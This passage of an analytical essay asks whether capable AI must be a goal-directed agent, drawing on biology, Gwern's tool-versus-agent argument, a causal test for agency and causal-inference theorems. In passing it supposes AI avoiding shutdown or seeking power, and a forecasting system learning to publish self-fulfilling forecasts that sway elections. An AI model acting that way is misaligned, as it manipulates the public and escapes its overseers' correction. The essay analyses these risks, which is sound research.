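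The third premise is the weakest. Jaeger and colleagues say that if you don't want anything, you can't realise what is relevant *for you*. This seems right, but most intellectual work requires finding what is relevant to a question. The arrival-time program can take account of school traffic even if nothing is relevant to the program itself. The driver's interest in arriving on time is enough to make the question worth asking.

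Jaeger and colleagues also distinguish between simulating a process and being that process. They accept that algorithms can approximate what organisms do but deny that living or thinking is itself a computation. Even if they are right, a simulated mathematician that writes down a valid proof has produced a real proof, whereas a simulated meal can't feed anyone. For much intellectual work, a close enough imitation would be as useful as the original, though it might have no experiences and no stake in the result.

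Roli and colleagues say that programs lack an internal history. Commenters on the forum post *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world* objected that programs do have one, because training leaves a language model with billions of learned numbers. This answers the charge that programs have no past, but not the charge that nothing matters to them.

The evidence from current systems is mixed. Genewein and colleagues mention AI runs that OpenAI used to construct a proof about the equations of fluid flow, and another project in which AI translated a 500,000-line program into a different programming language in under two weeks. But problems in mathematics and programming are unusually well defined. On open-ended research questions, early results suggest that AI agents still do significantly worse than people. The biological argument would predict this pattern, but it could also arise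 because developers find it easiest to train AI on work whose results they can check.

### Values without a life to protect

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) accepts much of this biology but draws a different conclusion about machines. He argues that evolution gave organisms internal shortcuts that stand in for natural selection. For instance, an animal that spits out a bitter berry rejects the poison before it can kill the animal. Language models have no life to protect and no drive to survive, and their goals come from their users, but he still calls them intelligent. He agrees with Jaeger and colleagues that machines have no goals of their own, but disagrees that this prevents them from recognising what is relevant.

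Heylighen thinks that language models learned from people to ignore most possibilities. Any thinker has to do this, because there are far too many to examine. If a chess player has about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, there are 30^60, or about 4 × 10^88, possible games. If a 500-word answer draws on a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^2000 possible answers. A language model avoids examining them all by continuing the text in ways that resemble what people have written, and people mostly wrote about what mattered to them. Heylighen concludes that the model has acquired human values along with human knowledge, and that the orthogonality thesis therefore doesn't apply to it.

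He is probably right that learning from human text gives a model a sense of what matters to people. But his calculation counts against exhaustive search, and an agent with a single strange goal doesn't need to search that way. Chess programs don't examine 4 × 10^88 games either. Like A* search, they rank options by how promising they look, in their case for the single goal of winning. A paperclip maximiser could rank its options in the same way for the goal of making paperclips.

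The orthogonality thesis alone does not refute the biological argument, because it assumes that we can describe how intelligent a system is separately from what it values. Jaeger and colleagues deny this, as does Heylighen, because they think that knowledge and values developed together and depend on each other. Anyone who disagrees has to challenge one of their premises, for example by showing that a system can recognise relevance with borrowed values.

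The biological argument also doesn't support the view that capable AI will have to be an agent. Jaeger and colleagues hold that no algorithm is a true agent, including the software in a self-driving car. If they are right, giving a program more autonomy won't make it as capable as a person. Very capable AI of the present kind would then be impossible, whether or not it was an agent in the engineers' sense.

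### The argument that an agent can act as a tool

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern makes a more practical case in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*:

1. An agent can do anything a tool can do, because it can choose to do nothing except answer questions.
2. An agent can also take actions that are not open to a tool.
3. So at any task, the best agent is at least as good as the best tool.

The argument has a simple mathematical form. If T is the set of ways a tool could behave, A is the set of ways an agent could behave, and everything in T is also in A, then

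max V(π) over A ≥ max V(π) over T,

where V measures how well the system does. Adding options to a list can't make the best option on it worse.

The "≥" allows for a tie. If a tool can always tell whether a number is prime, an agent can do no better at that task. Gwern acknowledges that someone could accept the argument and still believe that the best tools and the best agents are equally intelligent. His case that agents will usually be more intelligent depends on further evidence, much of it about systems that choose which data to learn from.

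He also states two conditions. The agent needs enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and a horizon long enough for later gains to make up for the reward it loses while exploring. An example from Legg and Hutter shows how long that can be. One agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 every round. Another spends 80 rounds exploring, earning 0.2 a round on average, and then earns 1.0 every round. After 100 rounds the explorer has 36 points, against about 90 for the other agent. It catches up only at round 640, so if the task ends before then, it finishes with fewer points than the agent that stopped exploring early.

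The inequality also compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, but a developer gets whatever training produces. An agent's longer list of options contains more bad ones, and training it may be harder. Gwern himself calls reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch". So a developer with limited time might end up with a tool that works better than the agent they could have trained instead, even though the best possible agent is at least as good as the best possible tool.

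The argument is more convincing about competition. Suppose a person approves each trade made by a trading program, and the approval accounts for half the total delay. Even an infinitely fast program would only make the pair twice as fast. In general, if the person takes up a share h of the time, speeding up everything else can make the whole process at most 1/h times as fast. Human approval can also introduce mistakes, as Gwern's history of human-computer chess teams shows. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used programs to check for blunders. By about 2007, teams were increasingly losing because their human members made mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square.

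The pressure to remove people from a process is weaker where the rest of the process is slow or mistakes have very serious consequences. A chemist who spends a day reviewing a proposed drug adds almost no time to a trial that lasts years. Gwern acknowledges that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but he expects the pressure to continue.

The orthogonality thesis is compatible with this argument, which doesn't depend on which final goal an agent has. Together they suggest that an agent can behave as a tool, but whether it will depends on what it wants. The sand-counter could answer a doctor's questions as well as any tool, but it might prefer to count sand. The best agent for the doctor is therefore one that pursues the doctor's goal, so the argument gives the doctor no reason to want an agent with goals of its own.

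### Needing a goal and needing one's own

People often move from saying that hard intellectual work needs a goal to saying that it needs a system with its own goal. A goal may be a system's own because the system represents it internally, keeps it from one task to the next, or chose it. A destination typed into a navigation program is the program's own goal only in the first sense.

Definitions of an agent differ on whether it must have its own agenda. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions from computer science. In one, from 1997, an autonomous agent acts "in pursuit of its own agenda". Another, from 1999, requires only that a system act autonomously to meet its design objectives. A program that spends all night fixing bugs on request clearly fits the 1999 definition, but it's much less clear that it has its own agenda.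 Showing that capable systems must be agents in the 1999 sense therefore wouldn't show that they must have their own agendas.

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) defines functional agency as the ability to generate actions towards an objective, represent how actions lead to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes. The paper describes this as autonomy in means, which is weaker than autonomy in ends, the ability to generate one's own goals. It also claims that a system needs a high degree of functional agency to carry out complex tasks in unfamiliar settings. So even people who closely connect capability with agency can accept that someone else sets the system's goals.

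Even if human beings pursue other people's goals only because they have goals of their own, it doesn't follow that the work itself requires such goals. A translator may accept a client's novel because she wants the fee or enjoys the work, but this explains only why she takes the job. A program that runs whenever someone presses a key needs no such motive to start.

The harder case is original research, where, as Yudkowsky pointed out, a program has to choose what to investigate. Heylighen thinks AI can set such intermediate goals, but only to serve a goal that a user has provided. If asked to discover something important about malaria, it could judge importance by what malaria researchers have valued before. It is much less clear whether this would be enough for research that changes what scientists consider important. Heylighen himself says that no simple measure could have identified the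 significance of Darwin's and Turing's work in advance. This is perhaps the best argument that some human work needs more than a supplied goal, but nobody has shown that such work needs a standing goal rather than, say, better judgment about what people would come to value.

### Agency without intelligence

In a 2023 article on ChatGPT, the philosopher Luciano Floridi described current AI as agency without intelligence, rather than intelligence without agency. In his view, engineers have built systems that can do things successfully without needing to be intelligent. One of his examples is the dishwasher, which cleans plates without washing them as a person does, partly because engineers built a box to suit the way it works. He thinks language models similarly produce useful text without understanding it.

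Floridi's definition of agency is undemanding. An agent interacts with its surroundings, can change its state without an outside prompt, and can change the rules by which it responds. It needs no beliefs, desires or intentions. His definition of intelligence, on the other hand, is much more demanding than Bostrom's, because skill at finding means to ends isn't enough. As a result, different writers classify the same chatbot in very different ways:

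| | Is it intelligent? | Is it an agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | To some degree, depending on its score | Yes, in the sense that it produces outputs |
| Heylighen | Yes | Not one with goals of its own |
| Jaeger and colleagues | No, it imitates thinking | No |
| Floridi | No | Yes |

Much of this disagreement is about words. Everyone in the table could agree that the chatbot wrote a competent legal summary. Floridi credits AI's successes to agency, which can sound like support for the claim that only agents can do what humans do, but the agency he has in mind doesn't require a final goal. A chatbot could be an agent in his sense and still have no reason to seek power or avoid being switched off.

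## A causal test for agency, applied to capable systems that do not run themselves

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation, such as a shop's rule of charging more for umbrellas when it rains. The definition comes with an experiment, without which it would settle little.

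"Discovering Agents" compares a company with a rock. The company sets its price to make a profit, and if it found out that its customers had become more sensitive to price, it would probably charge something different. The rock happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. Someone who only watched the two might think both were pursuing a result, until the market or the pipe changed.

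### How the test works

The paper's main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it reaches the square it chose 75% of the time and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese has a 90% chance of being in the right-hand square and a 10% chance of being in the left-hand one.

The experimenter begins by naming a decision, here the mouse's choice of direction, and an outcome, here whether it gets the cheese. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

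0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.30. A mouse that likes cheese will therefore go right. The experimenter then changes how the decision affects the outcome, for example by making the ice so slippery that the mouse reaches its chosen square only 25% of the time. Choosing right now gives

0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30,

and choosing left gives 0.70. If the mouse switches to choosing left, its old policy depended on where its choices led, and it passes the test.

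The mouse needs enough attempts to discover that the ice has changed. If the experimenter changes the ice for only one attempt after the mouse has formed its habit, the mouse will go right as usual and seem not to care about the cheese.

Kenton and colleagues add two checks. The first separates ends from means. Suppose the experimenter gives out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse is. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese. The second check rules out behaviour that changes for reasons unrelated to its consequences. For example, a mouse might turn towards the smell of cheese, wherever the cheese is, even in a cage where turning doesn't help it get any.

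The paper proves that, under strong assumptions, this procedure correctly identifies agents, their decisions and their goals. For example, the agents must always choose the best available policy, and the experimenter must be able to change every relevant relationship in a way the agents can learn about. Real systems rarely meet these conditions, and the procedure can go wrong in predictable ways. If the experimenter leaves the cheese off the list of variables to measure, the mouse will appear to value standing in a particular square. If a person and a robot share a goal, the procedure treats them as one agent. The second error matters for AI tools because a person and a program working together may pass the test even when it is unclear how much of the agency is the program's.

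### Whether retraining counts as adapting

A thermostat turns on a heater when a room gets cold. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still turn it on whenever the room is cold, making the room even colder. The thermostat doesn't adapt to the change, so by this test it isn't an agent. But engineers who knew about the cooler would have wired the thermostat differently, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

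Many machine-learning systems are in the same position. A program trained by reinforcement learning usually stops learning when its developers finish training it. If its actions later start to have different effects, it will still follow its old policy. But if the developers repeat the training in the changed world, they will get a different policy. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as an agent, but generally not the finished program.

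They think anyone looking for goal-directed behaviour should often include the creation process, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from it. This seems sensible, since the easiest way to predict a finished chess program's moves is to remember that its makers trained it to win. The program fails the strict version of the test but will still beat almost everyone who plays it, so failing that version doesn't make a system harmless.

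Including the training can also reveal influence that is easy to miss. Some researchers worry that systems that recommend articles may push readers towards extreme views, because extreme readers' clicks are easier to predict. One proposed remedy was to reward the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the reader, instead of for real clicks. Kenton and colleagues point out that this may fail if developers fitted the model to records of how earlier readers responded to recommendations. A change in how articles shift people's opinions would then change the model, and the system would learn to recommend different articles. It would be adapting to its own influence on readers, even though it was never rewarded for a real click.

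### Choosing an outcome and a frame

The test's result also depends on which outcome the experimenter names. In a common form of reinforcement learning, one component, the critic, estimates how much reward each action will bring, and another, the actor, takes the action with the highest estimate. Although the critic only makes predictions, Kenton and colleagues' procedure classifies it as an agent, because they model it as minimising the squared difference between its estimate and the actual reward.

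By the same reasoning, if retraining counts, any system trained on a score is an agent with respect to that score. The X-ray classifier's policy did change with its scoring: its reported chance of a fracture rose from 70% to 82% when its designer counted fractures double. This kind of agency is not very worrying. It matters more whether the classifier would adapt to its effects on something outside the score, such as which patients have operations. If surgeons started operating on everyone whose X-ray scored above 75%, retraining the original classifier on the same images would still produce an answer of 70%.

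Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that choices like these are unavoidable. In the account they start from, an agent has a boundary separating it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that judging whether a system meets any one of these conditions requires making some choice first, and they call the whole set of choices a reference frame.

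For example, a chess program might always play the same move in the same position. It adapts whenever the board changes if any change in output counts as adapting, but never adapts if only a change in its policy counts. Identifying a system's goals is also difficult because, as Karnofsky noted, one can fit preferences to any behaviour. One could say that a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so, and that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill. One needs some further principle, such as asking whether attributing a goal to the system helps to predict what it will do.

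Abel and colleagues make a philosophical argument and leave a mathematical definition of a frame and a formal proof to later work. They also call the choice of frame arbitrary, which seems too strong, though they accept that usefulness could guide it. A car's speed depends on the frame, but a police officer has good reason to measure it relative to the road. Someone who wants to know whether an AI will try to avoid being switched off should likewise ask about outcomes in the world, and should include training in the frame if the developers plan to train the system further. Abel and colleagues leave open whether intelligence requires agency.

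### Five capable systems and a mixed case

In the table, "passes" means the system's policy would change if its outputs affected the named outcome differently. In the last column, retraining counts as adapting unless otherwise noted.

| System | Training signal | Output | Who acts | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Human experts' moves, then results of games against itself | A move in Go | A person placed the stones | Passes for winning the game, fails for events outside it |
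| Chess network without search | Another program's estimates of the chance of winning | A score for each legal move | Simple code plays the highest-scoring move | Passes for winning only if the other program relabels the data |
| AlphaFold | Known protein structures | A predicted structure | Scientists | Fails |
| Machine-learned weather model | Records of past weather | A forecast | Forecasters and the public | Fails |
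| Language model trained only to predict text | The next word in existing text | Probabilities for the next word | A reader or other software | Fails, but can adapt without retraining to a goal in its input |
| AI forecasting system | Varies, but may include the accuracy of its forecasts | Searches, then a probability | Software runs the searches and people use the forecast | May pass for what it finds, and for the event itself if trained on live forecasts |

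#### AlphaGo

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. AlphaGo could not place stones on the board, so Aja Huang, one of its developers, read each of its moves from a screen and placed the stone.

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that searches through possible continuations using a policy network to select promising moves and a value network to evaluate positions. The developers trained the networks first on games between human experts and then by reinforcement learning on games the program played against itself.

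Suppose the rules of Go changed so that the player with less territory won. The trained AlphaGo program would still play to surround as much territory as possible. If the developers retrained it through self-play under the new rules, the resulting program would play to surround less. AlphaGo is therefore an agent with respect to winning at Go when its training is included.

The result is different if the outcome is whether Huang keeps placing stones. Suppose that moves near the corners bored him and made him more likely to leave. Self-play involves no people, so training would still produce the same policy. AlphaGo therefore had agency over the game, but not over what happened in the room where people were playing it.

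AlphaGo gives some support to the view that the best performance requires training towards a goal. As *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* points out, AlphaGo began by predicting human moves, and self-play then took it from professional to superhuman level, partly by letting it explore positions that never came up in the human games. But it became superhuman without any goal beyond winning at Go.

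#### A chess program that does not look ahead

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a program could play chess without searching through future moves. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and used Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess program, to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in each position. Stockfish had 50 milliseconds for each of the 15.3 billion estimates, so a single copy would have needed about 24 years to produce them.

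They then trained a network with 270 million parameters (adjustable numbers) to predict Stockfish's estimates. To play, simple code uses the network to score every legal move and picks the one with the highest score.

The network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, each counted as solved only if every move was right. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, solved 95.6% using a search of 400 simulations per move. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions had appeared in the network's training data, so memorisation can't explain the result.

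The network did much worse against other programs, with a rating of 2299. The version of Stockfish that labelled its data was rated 2713. By the usual formula, a player 414 points behind should expect to score about 8 points in 100 games. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people may resign lost positions where programs would play on, programs may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely, and ratings against the two groups may not be comparable.

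To apply the causal test, suppose the rules changed so that the player who was checkmated won. The trained network would still give high scores to moves that lead to checkmating its opponent. Retraining it on the old labels wouldn't help, because they were estimates for ordinary chess. But if Stockfish relabelled the positions under the new rules, the developers could train a network that got itself checkmated, because Stockfish's search works out what each move leads to and the network learns to approximate the result.

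The network only predicts numbers. If a programmer changed the surrounding code to pick the lowest score, the system would choose moves that were good for losing, but the network and its knowledge of chess would be unchanged. A user could also read the scores and choose a move herself. Karnofsky's separation of calculation from action therefore holds for this learned system, though the scores come without any explanation.

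The network has one weakness, which appears when it is winning easily and many moves get almost the same score. Because it has no record of its earlier moves, it may start one winning plan, switch to another and end up drawing or even losing. In one game, a smaller version of the network missed a forced checkmate in three moves and began one that took five. This weakness might seem to show that a good player needs a goal that lasts from move to move.

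Ruoss and colleagues dealt with this by using Stockfish. If the program's five best moves all score above 99% and Stockfish confirms this, the program plays the one Stockfish ranks highest. The claim that it plays without search therefore needs a small qualification. The weakness may also have come from the labels, because Ruoss and colleagues recorded every forced checkmate as a 100% chance of winning, however many moves it took. If the labels had distinguished a checkmate in three moves from one in five, the program could probably have finished its games by choosing the quickest checkmate each turn, without remembering a plan.

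#### Proteins and weather

AlphaFold, also from DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. It learned mainly from structures that laboratories had already determined. In a blind international assessment in 2020, its second version had a median score of 92.4 out of 100, close to the accuracy of laboratory methods. DeepMind and its partners have since published predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins.

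AlphaFold's predictions can't change how a protein folds, but they might affect whether a company tries to develop a drug. If companies started to prefer proteins whose predicted shapes looked simple, retraining AlphaFold on the same laboratory structures wouldn't make it predict simpler shapes, so it fails the test for drug development. Over time, its predictions may influence which proteins laboratories study, and the results may become training data for later versions. That could make the data less representative, but training would still reward only predictions that match the structures laboratories found.

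The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which supplies forecasts to national weather services, has run a machine-learned model in daily operation since February 2025, alongside an older model based on the equations of physics. When the centre introduced the new model, it reported improvements of up to 20% on some measures. The centre trained the model on decades of past weather. The model predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead and then uses that prediction as its next input, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps.

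A forecast of rain does not affect whether it rains, whereas traffic directions change traffic when enough drivers follow them. Forecasts do change what people do, however, and a human forecaster who feared being blamed for missing a storm might exaggerate the danger. The weather model had no comparable incentive, because its developers scored it against past weather and public reaction to a forecast could not improve that score.

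#### A language model trained only on text

A language model trained only to predict text is harder to classify, but it fails the test for the same reason as AlphaFold. Training adjusts the model to give a higher probability to whichever word came next in an existing document, and its predictions can't alter that document.

But a trained language model can respond to a new description of the world without retraining. Suppose a user writes that a boat's steering is reversed and asks which way to turn the wheel to go right. A competent model will answer "left". If the user had written that the steering was normal, it would have answered "right". Its answer therefore depends on how turning the wheel affects the boat, given the goal the user supplied. If the user had asked for a poem about boats instead, the goal of going right would not have affected the response.

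Miehling and colleagues, who base their definition of functional agency on the causal test, also distinguish this kind of adaptation from retraining. They say a language model adapts to its context by processing information differently while its parameters stay the same, whereas a thermostat doesn't adapt at all. But they think language models have learned only correlations between prompts and responses, while a self-driving car has a model of how steering changes its position. There are theorems about how much a system must know about cause and effect to adapt, but the boat example can't show which kind of knowledge the model used.

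A language model's ability to imitate agents also complicates the idea that predictors are safe. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* discusses the worry that a very intelligent tool might contain planning processes that find and carry out dangerous plans. Gwern writes that he considered this worry mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, could imitate agents after learning only to predict text.

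It is hard to say how capable text prediction alone can make a model, because the leading systems in mathematics and programming have usually had further training. In the chess study, Ruoss and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a general language model that had learned to predict text. It solved 66.5% of the puzzles and had a rating of 1755 against other programs, which is respectable but far below the specialised network. Even this model had some further training, in following instructions, so its results don't show what prediction could do by itself.

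#### AI forecasting systems

Some AI systems in 2026 forecast events such as elections and interest rate changes. Such a system may use a language model to choose searches, read the results and then give a probability. The causal test can give different results for the system's two kinds of decision, what to look up and what probability to report.

Suppose one news archive starts returning articles from the wrong year. If the developers reward the system for accurate forecasts and let that reward shape its searches, retraining will teach it to use another archive, so the system passes the test with respect to its searches. If the developers wrote a fixed list of searches instead, the system fails, though it may be just as good at turning the articles into a probability.

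For the probability itself, the result depends on which questions the developers used in training, because predictions can be self-fulfilling, as Bengio and colleagues warn. A common way to score a forecast is by its squared error, where the result counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose that a forecast of 50% would leave a candidate's chance of winning at 50%. The expected error is then 0.25. Suppose also that a forecast of 90% would persuade so many people to join the winning side that her chance really became 90%. The expected error would be

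0.9 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.1 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.09.

Each forecast would be accurate if the system published it, but the second would get a better score because it would make the election more predictable. Rewarding the system for its published forecasts of live elections could therefore teach it to choose the second. Training it only on past elections would avoid this, just as training on past journeys did for the arrival-time program. Real forecasts are unlikely to move a candidate's chances by 40 percentage points, but even a small effect could lead training to favor forecasts that make elections more predictable.

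The two versions might look identical to a user. Both would read the news and display a number, and both could affect the election only through what people did with the forecast.

### What these systems borrow from agents

The results show that a system can do some things that take human intelligence without being an agent. Working out protein structures once took skilled people months or years of laboratory work, and AlphaFold often predicts them well without adapting to any effect its predictions have on the world. AlphaGo, by contrast, did have a goal, but it reached a superhuman level without autonomy, since a person carried out every move.

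These examples do not refute the claim that no single non-agent could do all human intellectual work. AlphaFold can't forecast the weather, and playing chess or Go doesn't require deciding which game is worth playing. A language model covers many more subjects, but the best evidence of broad ability comes from systems that developers have trained to do more than predict text.

The systems also depend on work done by agents or by programs that search. The chess network learned from a program that looks ahead, and Ruoss and colleagues say that their method is unlikely to do much better than the program it copies. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that training a Go program on randomly generated boards, with moves evaluated by random play, would work much less well than training it on human games, because human players have already concentrated on the tiny fraction of positions that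 arise in good play. Similarly, scientists chose the experiments that produced AlphaFold's data, and people with goals wrote the text that language models learn from.

This dependence doesn't always limit a system to what its source could do. The European weather model was trained on reconstructions of past weather made partly with a physics-based model, yet it now outperforms physics-based forecasts on some measures. AlphaFold has predicted protein structures that no laboratory had determined. A system can evidently go beyond its examples without acting in the world, at least where there are plenty of examples and a reliable way to score the answers.

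People also supplied the questions and decided what to do with the answers. A biologist using AlphaFold chooses a protein, judges whether its predicted structure is plausible and runs the next experiment. If she and the program count as one system, it easily passes the causal test, because she would change her plans if her experiments stopped working. Her part may take only a few minutes for routine questions, but in original research, choosing the question and the experiment may be most of the work.

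## Whether a system must act to learn cause and effect

Biologists run experiments because they often can't tell what causes what just by watching cells. Some people conclude that an AI would also have to experiment to understand cause and effect, and would therefore have to be an agent. If they are right, an AI that only makes predictions could never do much of the work of doctors, engineers and scientists, however much data it had, because that work depends on knowing what effect a change would have.

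### A drug that looks useless

Suppose half of a hospital's patients have a severe form of a disease and half have a mild form. Doctors give a certain drug to 80% of the severe patients and 20% of the mild ones. The drug raises the chance of recovery by 20 percentage points in both groups:

| | Recover with the drug | Recover without it |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 50% | 30% |
| Mild | 90% | 70% |

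Someone who simply compares treated patients with untreated ones will get the opposite impression. Severe cases make up 80% of the treated patients, so the share who recover is

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58%.

Only 20% of the untreated patients are severe, so the share who recover is

0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 70% = 62%.

The treated patients do worse because they were sicker to begin with. If the doctors gave the drug to everyone, half of those taking it would have severe cases and half mild ones, and 70% would recover. If they gave it to nobody, 50% would recover. Statisticians call severity a confounder because it affects both who gets the drug and who recovers. They write P(recovery | drug) = 0.58 for the recovery rate observed among treated patients, and P(recovery | do(drug)) = 0.70 for the rate if the doctors gave everyone the drug.

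A program that never treats anyone can still work out the second number if the hospital records severity. It finds the recovery rate among treated patients in each severity group, then averages the two rates, weighting each by that group's share of all the hospital's patients.

If the records leave out severity, the program can't work out whether the drug helps. Imagine a second hospital where doctors toss a coin to decide who gets the drug, and where the drug lowers the recovery rate from 62% to 58%. In either hospital, the records of 1,000 patients would show about 290 recoveries among 500 treated patients and 310 among 500 untreated ones. Giving the drug to everyone would help in the first hospital and do harm in the second, but the program couldn't tell the two apart, however many more records of this kind it had.

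Even when the hospital records severity, the calculation assumes that severity came before the treatment and that nothing else affects both treatment and recovery. If nurses assessed severity a week after treatment, the drug might already have changed it, and the same averaging would give a wrong answer. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) point out in *Causal Inference* that working out the consequences of interventions always takes assumptions beyond those needed to find associations.

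### Seeing, doing and imagining

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues prove a general version of this result in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (2020). They sort questions into three layers, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Questions about seeing concern what one fact suggests about another, such as what a symptom suggests about a disease. Questions about doing concern what would happen if someone intervened, such as whether taking an aspirin would cure a headache. Questions about imagining concern what would have happened if things had been different, such as whether the headache would have gone away without the aspirin.

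Their causal hierarchy theorem is that data from one layer are almost never enough to answer questions in a higher one. The exceptions depend on coincidences so exact that numbers picked at random would have no chance of producing one. More computing power doesn't help, but partial knowledge of how the system works can help, such as a diagram showing that severity affects treatment and recovery.

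Acting is not always enough to answer questions on the third layer. Suppose the doctors ran a perfect trial on severe patients and found that 50% recovered with the drug and 30% without it. The drug might rescue 20% of these patients and harm none. Or it might rescue 50% and prevent the recovery of the 30% who would have recovered without it. If a severe patient takes the drug and recovers, the chance that the drug caused her recovery could therefore be anywhere from 40% to 100%. The doctors who ran the trial can't narrow this range any further than someone who read about it.

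The theorem concerns the kind of data a learner has, regardless of who collected them. Bareinboim and colleagues give supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples, as the typical machine-learning activity for the layer of seeing, and reinforcement learning for the layer of doing. But a program could use supervised learning on the records of a trial in which doctors tossed coins to decide who got a treatment. It would then have data about doing, though it had never treated a patient. Most people also learn about medicines without treating patients themselves.

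An observer can learn what a drug does even if nobody runs an experiment. Suppose the first hospital's drug shipment fails to arrive one month, so nobody gets the drug, and overall recovery falls from its usual 60% to 50%. If the patients who normally go untreated still recover at their usual 62%, those who would normally have had the drug must be recovering at 38%, because the two groups are the same size and average 50%. With the drug, they usually recover at 58%, so it adds 20 points for the kind of patient who usually gets it. The observer doesn't need to know about severity to work this out, but must assume that nothing else changed that month. This also doesn't establish what the drug would do for the other patients.

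### What the theorems about agents prove

Two more recent theorems can seem to tie causal knowledge to agency. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that any agent that performs well under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. The agent has to handle each change without retraining, knowing only what has changed. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had an unfamiliar treatment. She can't make random decisions to see what happens, so she has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases cause symptoms.

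The proof shows how to recover the causal model from the agent's decisions alone. A simplified version uses the drug. Suppose a program scores a point each time it correctly predicts whether a patient will recover. An examiner announces that everyone will get the drug, but that with probability q an unrelated complication will prevent recovery. The chance of recovery is then

0.7 × (1 − q),

so a program that knows the drug's effect will switch from predicting recovery to predicting none when q passes about 29%. By finding the switching point, the examiner can work backwards to the 70%. A program that took 58% to be the effect of giving everyone the drug would switch at about 14%, and it would make the wrong prediction whenever q was between 14% and 29%. With enough questions of this kind, the examiner can reconstruct the causes of everything that affects the score. If the program's decisions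 are slightly worse than the best possible ones, the reconstruction will be slightly wrong too.

Richens and Everitt prove the theorem for systems whose decisions do not affect their environment, as in classification, although the paper's title calls them agents. They expect the result to extend to systems that do affect their environment, but they don't prove it. The theorem holds however the system was trained, provided the training data contained enough information to identify the causal model. So a predictor trained on good trial records could meet its conditions.

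The robustness requirement is strict because the system has to cope with changes to every relevant variable. Richens and Everitt expect systems that can handle fewer changes to have less complete causal models. They point out that AlphaFold is accurate but has done little to improve scientists' understanding of how proteins fold. This is compatible with the theorem, since accurately predicting the structures of ordinary proteins is much easier than coping with arbitrary changes to the chemistry.

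Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related result about systems that do act. Their agent receives a goal as an input, so it has only supplied goals. One example is a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine or find an engineer. A goal can consist of many sub-goals in sequence. The theorem is that if an agent does reasonably well on goals with up to n sub-goals, anyone who can query it can work out the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

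√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))),

where δ measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible success rate.

The mouse on the icy floor had a 75% chance of reaching the square it chose. An examiner could work out this figure to within about 6 percentage points if the mouse performed perfectly on goals with up to 101 sub-goals. The bound is the same for a mouse that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible mouse, if its goals have up to 1,001 sub-goals. The examiner repeatedly offers the mouse a choice between two goals and notes which one it pursues. For instance, given a choice between slipping at most 20 times in 100 attempts and slipping more than 20 times, a mouse that knows how slippery the ice is will choose the second.

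Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action doesn't need such a model. They construct an agent that always makes the best choice for immediate goals but whose behaviour reveals nothing about the probabilities. So acting successfully does not guarantee causal knowledge. Their main theorem covers only environments that the agent can observe completely, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that see only part of their environment.

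Neither theorem shows that causal knowledge requires agency, because both assume a capable system and conclude that it has the knowledge. A good harbour pilot must know where the water is deep, but a chart can hold the same information without steering anything. The procedure that Richens and colleagues describe extracts the system's causal knowledge as a table of probabilities. The table can be used to predict what an action would do, but it has no preference for any outcome. Richens and colleagues also describe proposed AI systems that only answer questions as "essentially world models".

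This doesn't show that anyone could have built the model of the environment without the agent. In their experiment, however, Richens and colleagues trained the agent on records of random movement through an environment with 20 states and five possible actions. Nobody had chosen the movements to reach a goal or to be informative. Agents trained on longer records could reach more complicated goals, and the models extracted from those agents were more accurate.

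Some developers now train prediction and decision-making separately. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a language model that predicts how an environment will respond to an agent's actions. The developers study it both as a separate simulator and as part of a single system that also makes decisions. They think a capable general agent should have both abilities, but this doesn't rule out a system that can only predict.

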